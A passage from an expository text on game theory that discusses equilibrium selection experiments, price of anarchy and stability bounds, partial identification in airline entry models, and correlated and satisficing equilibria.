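*General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) reports an unusually broad test of Harsanyi and Selten's selection theory, although its games have only two players and no network. Each player picks a whole number and earns points that usually depend on that number, plus a possible bonus, for example for picking exactly one less than the other player. Manning and Horton drew about 1,500 games at random from 883,320 of this kind. In the final sample, 4,249 people each played one game once. Manning and Horton modified the selection procedure to choose only symmetric equilibria, and it produced a prediction for 1,487 games. Only 467 of these had a single symmetric equilibrium, and one game in the sample had 10,051.

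In these games, 30.4% of people chose the number that the selected equilibrium made most likely. Since the games offered between 6 and 21 numbers, a random guess at a person's choice would be right about 9% of the time. The rule therefore helps predict the most popular choice. But 53.6% of people chose a number that the selected equilibrium gave zero probability.

To allow for such choices, Manning and Horton assumed that people follow the equilibrium most of the time and otherwise choose at random. If the random share is 5%, 10% or 20%, treating every number as equally likely fits the data better than the selected equilibrium. At 30%, the equilibrium fits slightly better. They also tested simulated players based on a language model, with instructions describing different depths of strategic reasoning. With a random share of 20%, the simulated players gave people's actual choices 1.38 times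 as much probability as the equilibrium did.

People who play an unfamiliar game once may not be following any equilibrium, in which case no selection rule could predict their choices well. These results therefore do not show that the rule usually selects the wrong equilibrium.

### From small groups to large networks

The best-shot and public-goods experiments that gave people full information used groups of only four or five. Charness and colleagues avoided full information on their 20-person networks partly because there would have been very many equilibria. These experiments therefore don't cover large networks with full information, where predicting a single equilibrium is hardest.

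Small-group results can be used to estimate how reliably individuals follow an equilibrium. If each of five players independently follows one with probability 87.6%, all five do so 52% of the time, close to the 52.5% in Innsbruck. With 300 equally reliable players, the probability that all of them do so is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸. A forecaster who knew which equilibrium they were following would still predict 87.6% of individual choices correctly.

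It is harder to infer whether 300 people would follow the same equilibrium. On the row of five, only one equilibrium has three buyers. On a ring of 30, two equilibria have the most buyers, and in both of them every other player buys. If people start this pattern at different places, two borrowers can end up next to each other where the patterns meet. Each still has a buyer on the other side, so the result is a different equilibrium. A large network could settle into any of a great many such equilibria, even if people in every neighbourhood behaved as they do in the laboratory.

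Short experiments also leave open whether groups would get closer to equilibrium with more time. In Innsbruck, groups were in equilibrium much more often in the second half, so more rounds might have brought them closer. More time did not help in Utrecht, where Rosenkranz and Weitzel let groups play for 40 rounds on the ring and the fully connected network. Only one group on each network stayed in an equilibrium for at least three rounds, and neither equilibrium lasted. Experiments of this length also cannot test long-run predictions based on rare mistakes.

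## Predicting without choosing an equilibrium

A forecaster who can't tell which equilibrium players will reach may still be able to predict something that holds in all of them. Some forecasters instead assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, or replace Nash equilibrium with a condition that is easier for players to meet.

### The price of anarchy

In *Worst-case equilibria*, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999) proposed comparing the worst equilibrium with the best possible outcome. The ratio between the two is now called the price of anarchy. When outcomes are measured by their costs, it is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost.

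For some games, theorists can bound this ratio without finding any equilibria. One example is a congestion game in which each user of a road faces a delay equal to the number of users on that road. *The Price of Anarchy of Finite Congestion Games* (Christodoulou and Koutsoupias, 2005) proves that the total delay in any pure equilibrium is at most 5/2 times the optimum. If n_r is the number of users of road r in the equilibrium and o_r is the number in the optimal arrangement, the total delays are C = Σ n_r² and OPT = Σ o_r².

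In equilibrium, no player gains by switching to their optimal route. On each road of that route, the player would pay at most n_r + 1. Adding up this condition over all players gives

C ≤ Σ o_r (n_r + 1).

For any whole numbers n and o that are zero or more, o(n + 1) ≤ n²/3 + 5o²/3. Therefore

C ≤ C/3 + (5/3) OPT, or C ≤ (5/2) OPT.

The bound also holds if the travel time on each road rises in a straight line with its traffic. If each driver has a negligible effect on traffic, the bound is 4/3.

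A game with three players and six roads reaches the limit of 5/2. Each player has a short route and a long one:

| Player | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | g1, h1 | g2, h2, h3 |
| 2 | g2, h2 | g3, h3, h1 |
| 3 | g3, h3 | g1, h1, h2 |

If all three players take their short routes, nobody shares a road and each has a cost of 2. If all three take their long routes, each has a cost of 5, with 1 from a g road and 2 from each of two h roads. If one player then switched to the short route, that player would share one road with two others and another road with one other, and would still have a cost of 5. Both arrangements are therefore equilibria, with total costs of 6 and 15, and they are the only pure equilibria.

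Equilibria that reach the theoretical limit are fragile. In this example, one player can switch to the short route without losing anything, and the other two then gain by switching too. A bound on the worst equilibrium doesn't reflect how easily players would leave it.

The bound also applies only to the total cost. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias describe a game with 91 players in which everyone has a cost of 10 at the optimum. In one equilibrium, 90 of them still have a cost of 10, but the remaining player has a cost of 100. The total rises by only about 10%, from 910 to 1,000. In games of this kind, the highest individual cost can exceed its optimal value by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of players.

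### The price of stability

The price of stability compares the best equilibrium with the optimum. It matters when somebody can recommend an equilibrium to the players, as the designer of a network protocol can. *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, by Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues, studies k users who each need to connect certain points. The users of each link split its cost equally.

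Suppose 100 users can each connect through either a link that costs 1 or one that costs 99. If everyone uses the expensive link, each pays 0.99, and a user who switched alone would pay 1. This equilibrium costs 99 times the optimum, but it is strict, so it is not fragile like the one above. In general, the price of anarchy in this game can be as high as k.

The best equilibrium is much closer to the optimum. If x users share a link of price p, the link contributes p × H(x) to Rosenthal's potential, where H(x) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/x. With k users, the potential of any arrangement is at least its total cost and at most H(k) times that cost. Users here try to lower their costs, so each improving move lowers the potential. If they start at the optimum and keep making improving moves, they reach an equilibrium whose potential is no higher than the optimum's. That equilibrium costs at most H(k) ×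 OPT, and H(k) is about 5.19 for 100 users.

Anshelevich and colleagues also show that this limit is tight. Suppose each of k users can either share a link that costs slightly more than 1 or use a private link, which costs user i 1/i. The total cost is lowest when everyone shares, but user k would then pay slightly more than 1/k, so user k leaves. User k − 1 then faces slightly more than 1/(k − 1) and leaves too, and so on until all have private links at a total cost of H(k). Even when a low-cost equilibrium exists, the designer may not be able to find it, because deciding whether any equilibrium falls below a given cost is NP-hard.

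Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005) prove in *On the price of anarchy and stability of correlated equilibria* that, for congestion games with straight-line costs, the price of stability is at most 1.6 and can reach at least 1.577. When players want to match their neighbours, the price of stability is 1, because everyone choosing the most valuable option is an equilibrium. Davis and colleagues show that the price of anarchy in such games is at most the value of the best option times the sum of 1/value over all options. With two options worth 1 and 2, this bound is 2 × (1 + 1/2) = 3, whatever the network.

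### Between the two bounds

In a best-shot game on separate triangles, both ratios are exactly 1, so the bounds determine the total payoff but not who buys.

In other games, even the total cost is uncertain. Suppose 300 drivers play 100 separate copies of the three-player game above. The combined game has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, pure equilibria, with total costs from 600 to 1,500. The two ratios determine this range but not how many equilibria have each total cost, or which equilibria players tend to reach.

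Most equilibria can be far from both the best and the worst equilibrium. In the random games with payoffs of 0 or 1 described earlier, the formulas of Quattropani and Scarsini imply a price of anarchy of about 4.4 and a price of stability of 1. The corresponding ratio for almost all equilibria is 1.5.

### Two firms and one route

Economists who estimate payoffs from behaviour face the same problem in reverse, since they observe an outcome but not how the players came to choose that equilibrium. Suppose airlines A and B each decide whether to serve a route. Each airline's profit from serving it alone is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 2, independently of the other's. If both serve it, each earns 1 less than it would alone. The airlines know both profits, but the economist knows only the probabilities.

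An airline that would earn a profit below 0 when alone on the route never enters. One that would earn between 0 and 1 enters only if the other stays out, and one that would earn above 1 always enters. Each airline is equally likely to be any of these three types. The table shows which airlines serve the route in a pure equilibrium, and each cell has a probability of 1/9.

| | B never enters | B enters only if alone | B always enters |
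|---|---|---|---|
| **A never enters** | nobody | B | B |
| **A enters only if alone** | A | A or B | B |
| **A always enters** | A | A | both |

The middle cell has two equilibria, so the probability that A alone serves the route is between 3/9, if B always gets the route in that cell, and 4/9, if A always does. The probability that exactly one airline serves it is 7/9 whichever equilibrium occurs. In 1990, Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss estimated payoffs from the number of firms in a market because that number was the same in every equilibrium of their model.

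Boyan Jovanovic analysed in 1989 what we can learn from data about models with several equilibria. Tamer (2003), in *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria*, calls a two-player model like this one incomplete because it does not predict a unique outcome for some payoffs. Tamer shows that the payoffs can still be identified, for example if an observed factor affects only one firm's profit and varies enough.

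Without such a factor, the data may leave a range of possible payoffs. Suppose the economist doesn't know how much each airline loses when the other enters, and calls these losses a and b. The data show that A alone serves 40% of routes, B alone 37.8%, both 11.1% and neither 11.1%. The share of routes with both airlines implies that

(2 − a)(2 − b) = 1.

The share that A serves alone must lie between the lower and upper bounds for each candidate pair of losses:

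2 + (2 − a)b ≤ 3.6 ≤ 2 + 2b,

where all three quantities are in ninths. Together, these conditions put a between 0.7 and 1.17. It is 0.7 if B always gets the routes that either could serve alone, and 1.17 if A always does. The corresponding values of b are 1.23 and 0.8. More data of the same kind would not narrow these ranges, because the uncertainty comes from not knowing how the airlines select an equilibrium. Economists call this partial identification.

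### American airline routes

*Market structure and multiple equilibria in airline markets* (Ciliberto and Tamer, 2009) applied this approach to 2,742 routes between US airports in 2001. The players were American, Delta, United, Southwest, a group of four medium-sized airlines and a group of small low-cost carriers. For each set of candidate payoffs, Ciliberto and Tamer simulated many markets and listed their equilibria, which gave lower and upper bounds on the probability of each combination of airlines serving a route. They then kept the payoffs whose bounds fitted the observed frequencies.

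If every airline has the same effect on its competitors' profits, all equilibria for a route have the same number of airlines. Even then, the model had several equilibria on 83.7% of routes, each with a different set of airlines. When the effects could differ between airlines, 95.1% of routes had several equilibria, and on 52.3% even the number of airlines differed between equilibria. For example, a route may support either one large airline or two small ones.

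The estimates were still informative. On the model's scale of profits, the presence of low-cost carriers lowered a competitor's profit by between 14.6 and 19.6, compared with between 8.8 and 10.9 for American. These ranges do not overlap, so the conclusion that low-cost carriers are tougher competitors does not depend on how airlines select an equilibrium. Earlier researchers avoided the multiplicity by assuming that all airlines have equal effects, but this assumption also changed other results. With it, the estimated effect of a route's length on profit was between 4.4 and 7.0, compared with 0.1 to 1.0 without it.

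The model was much worse at predicting individual routes. Ciliberto and Tamer counted a prediction as correct if the observed combination of airlines matched any of the model's equilibria. Even by this generous standard, the model was right on only about 33% of routes.

Ciliberto, Murry and Tamer (2016), in *Market Structure and Competition*, extended the method to airlines that also choose prices, and simulated a merger between US Airways and American.

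### Bounds for large networks

Six players who each enter or stay out have only 64 combinations of choices, but a large network has far too many for a computer to list all the equilibria. Even with few players, the calculations can be slow. In Ciliberto and Ina Jäkel's 2021 study of large exporters, the estimation took a week.

In 2020, Shuyang Sheng proposed a way around this for games in which people choose their links. Sheng bounds the probabilities of small pieces of a network, such as the links among three or four people, rather than the probability of the entire network. In simulations, small pieces were enough to give informative bounds on people's preferences.

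The width of such bounds depends on the question. In a best-shot game on a large random network with three links per player, every player buys in some equilibria and not in others. If the forecaster knows nothing about how players select an equilibrium, the probability that a given player buys can be anything from 0 to 1, but the share of players who buy is between about 26% and 46%, and the probability that two given neighbours both buy is exactly 0. Observing who buys would also reveal little about the price, because the pure equilibria are the same at every price between 0 and 1.

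### Probabilities for the outcomes

Some forecasters want a probability for each outcome instead of a range. The simplest way to get one is to treat all equilibria as equally likely, as Paul Bjorn and Quang Vuong did in 1985 when estimating payoffs. For the 300 drivers above, this predicts that about half of the 100 groups will be in the bad equilibrium, for a total cost of about 1,050. Earlier examples showed that equal weights can be badly wrong.

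Another option is to weight each equilibrium by its basin of attraction, the share of starting points that lead to it. In each group of three drivers, seven of the eight possible starting combinations lead to the good equilibrium if drivers take turns and move only when they gain. The eighth is the bad equilibrium. If all starting points are equally likely, the predicted total cost is about 713. If each driver instead starts on the long route with probability 0.9, 73% of groups start in the bad equilibrium and stay there, and the predicted cost rises to about 1,256. The weights also depend on the learning rule, so this method requires assumptions about how players start and learn in place of an assumption about which equilibrium they choose.

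A researcher with data on many similar games can estimate the probabilities of different equilibria. Patrick Bajari, Han Hong and Stephen Ryan proposed a method that estimates these probabilities together with the payoffs. But the estimated probabilities may not carry over to a new policy or a different network.

David Wolpert goes further and assigns probabilities to all strategy profiles, including those that are not equilibria. In this approach, which he calls predictive game theory, the forecaster starts with a prior distribution over the players' mixed strategies and updates it using assumptions about how rational they are. The best single forecast depends on which kinds of error the forecaster most wants to avoid, and it need not be an equilibrium. For example, a forecaster might sensibly predict that each player in a triangle has a 1/3 chance of buying, even though for most prices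 no equilibrium has all three buying with that probability.

The objection is that the prior and the measure of rationality can determine the answer. For example, suppose a player's regret is the amount they could save by switching alone, and each combination of routes in the three-driver game has a weight of e^(−total regret). The two equilibria have no regret, and the other six combinations each have a total regret of 4. The equilibria then split about 95% of the probability equally, even though one of them breaks down after one driver switches routes at no loss. A measure that accounted for the risk of such switches would favour the good equilibrium.

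### Correlated equilibrium

Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974. Suppose a mediator draws a combination of actions from a known probability distribution and privately tells each player their own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying when everyone else obeys. Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition, and so does any lottery between Nash equilibria.

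In the first server game, a mediator could toss a coin to decide which user gets the fast server. Each user would then get 2.5 on average, compared with 1.5 in the mixed equilibrium. Other correlated equilibria help much less. One sends both users to the fast server with probability 3/5, and otherwise tosses a coin to decide who gets it. A user told to go there expects the other to be there too with probability 3/4, and so has no reason to disobey. The probability that both users choose the fast server can be anything from 0 to 0.6 in a correlated equilibrium, but only 0 or 0.5625 in a Nash equilibrium.

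A coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker requirement than a correlated equilibrium. Players must decide whether to obey before they hear the recommendation, and those who don't obey must choose one fixed action. With two actions per player, the two concepts are the same, because always choosing the slow server differs from obeying only when the recommendation is the fast one. With more actions, the coarse version generally allows more distributions.

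The main attraction of these concepts is that simple learning rules lead to them. In 2000, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell described a rule in which players calculate how much more they would have earned by playing another action every time they played their current one. They then switch to that action with a probability proportional to this gain. If everyone follows the rule, the frequencies of the combinations of actions played approach the set of correlated equilibria. Even simpler rules, in which players only compare their past payoffs with what they would have earned by always playing a single action, lead to coarse correlated equilibria.

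These rules can work quickly even in large groups. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and each player has two actions, a standard rule of the second kind keeps each player's average regret below 0.006 over 10,000 rounds, however many players there are. The bound applies to averages over the whole history, so players may keep changing their actions forever, and the averages need not settle on one distribution.

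The 5/2 bound also holds for coarse correlated equilibria, because its proof compares each player's cost only with the cost of one fixed route, which is the comparison that defines such an equilibrium. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias extended the bound to correlated equilibria, and in 2009 Tim Roughgarden showed that any proof of this kind also covers coarse correlated equilibria. If each of N drivers has an average regret of at most ε, the average total cost is at most 5/2 × OPT + 3/2 × Nε. A forecaster can therefore put an upper bound on the average total cost even if drivers never settle on a Nash equilibrium.

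Other predictions become weaker. In every pure equilibrium of a best-shot game on a triangle, all three players have access to the good. But if the price is 1/4, there is a correlated equilibrium with a 2/11 chance (about 18%) that nobody buys. Each player told not to buy faces a 1/4 chance that nobody else will buy, so buying would not help.

### Second-best responses

*Satisficing Equilibrium* (Pradelski and Tarbush, 2026) relaxes the requirement that players optimise. In a satisficing equilibrium, each player chooses one of their k best actions given the others' actions. With k = 1 this is a pure Nash equilibrium, and with k = 2 players may also choose their second-best action.

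One advantage is that such equilibria exist in more games. Large games with random preferences often have no pure Nash equilibrium, but Pradelski and Tarbush prove that almost all have a combination in which one player chooses a second-best action and everybody else a best response. They also find that the concept fits some experimental behaviour that pure equilibrium cannot explain. In one game, two players each ask for 11 to 20 shekels, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. The game has no pure equilibrium, but people tended to ask for high amounts, which is consistent with values of k up to 4.

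Pradelski and Tarbush also claim that their concept gives sharp predictions in most games. They measure sharpness by precision, the share of all combinations of actions that a concept rules out, and prove that precision is close to 1 in almost all games with many players, as long as nobody chooses their worst action. But a high precision can leave a huge number of outcomes. Suppose 30 players have three actions each and random preferences. Each player's action is among their best two with a probability of 2/3, so an average of

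3³⁰ × (2/3)³⁰ = 2³⁰

combinations qualify, or about a billion, compared with an average of one pure Nash equilibrium. The precision is still 99.9995%.

Satisficing equilibrium cannot reduce the number of equilibria in games with exponentially many pure Nash equilibria, because each of those is also a satisficing equilibrium. Players in the best-shot game and the SK game have only two actions, so allowing everyone a second-best response rules out no outcome.

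With three actions, satisficing equilibrium rules out some arrangements, but far fewer than Nash equilibrium does. In the earlier example of thirty users and three identical wireless access points, only 2.7% of arrangements are pure Nash equilibria. If users may also choose second-best responses, an arrangement qualifies unless the busiest access point has at least two more users than each of the others. That leaves about 7.5 × 10¹³ arrangements, or 37% of the total, and the precision falls from 97.3% to 63%. Every pure Nash equilibrium has exactly ten users at each access point, whereas a satisficing equilibrium can have 15 at each of two and none at the third.
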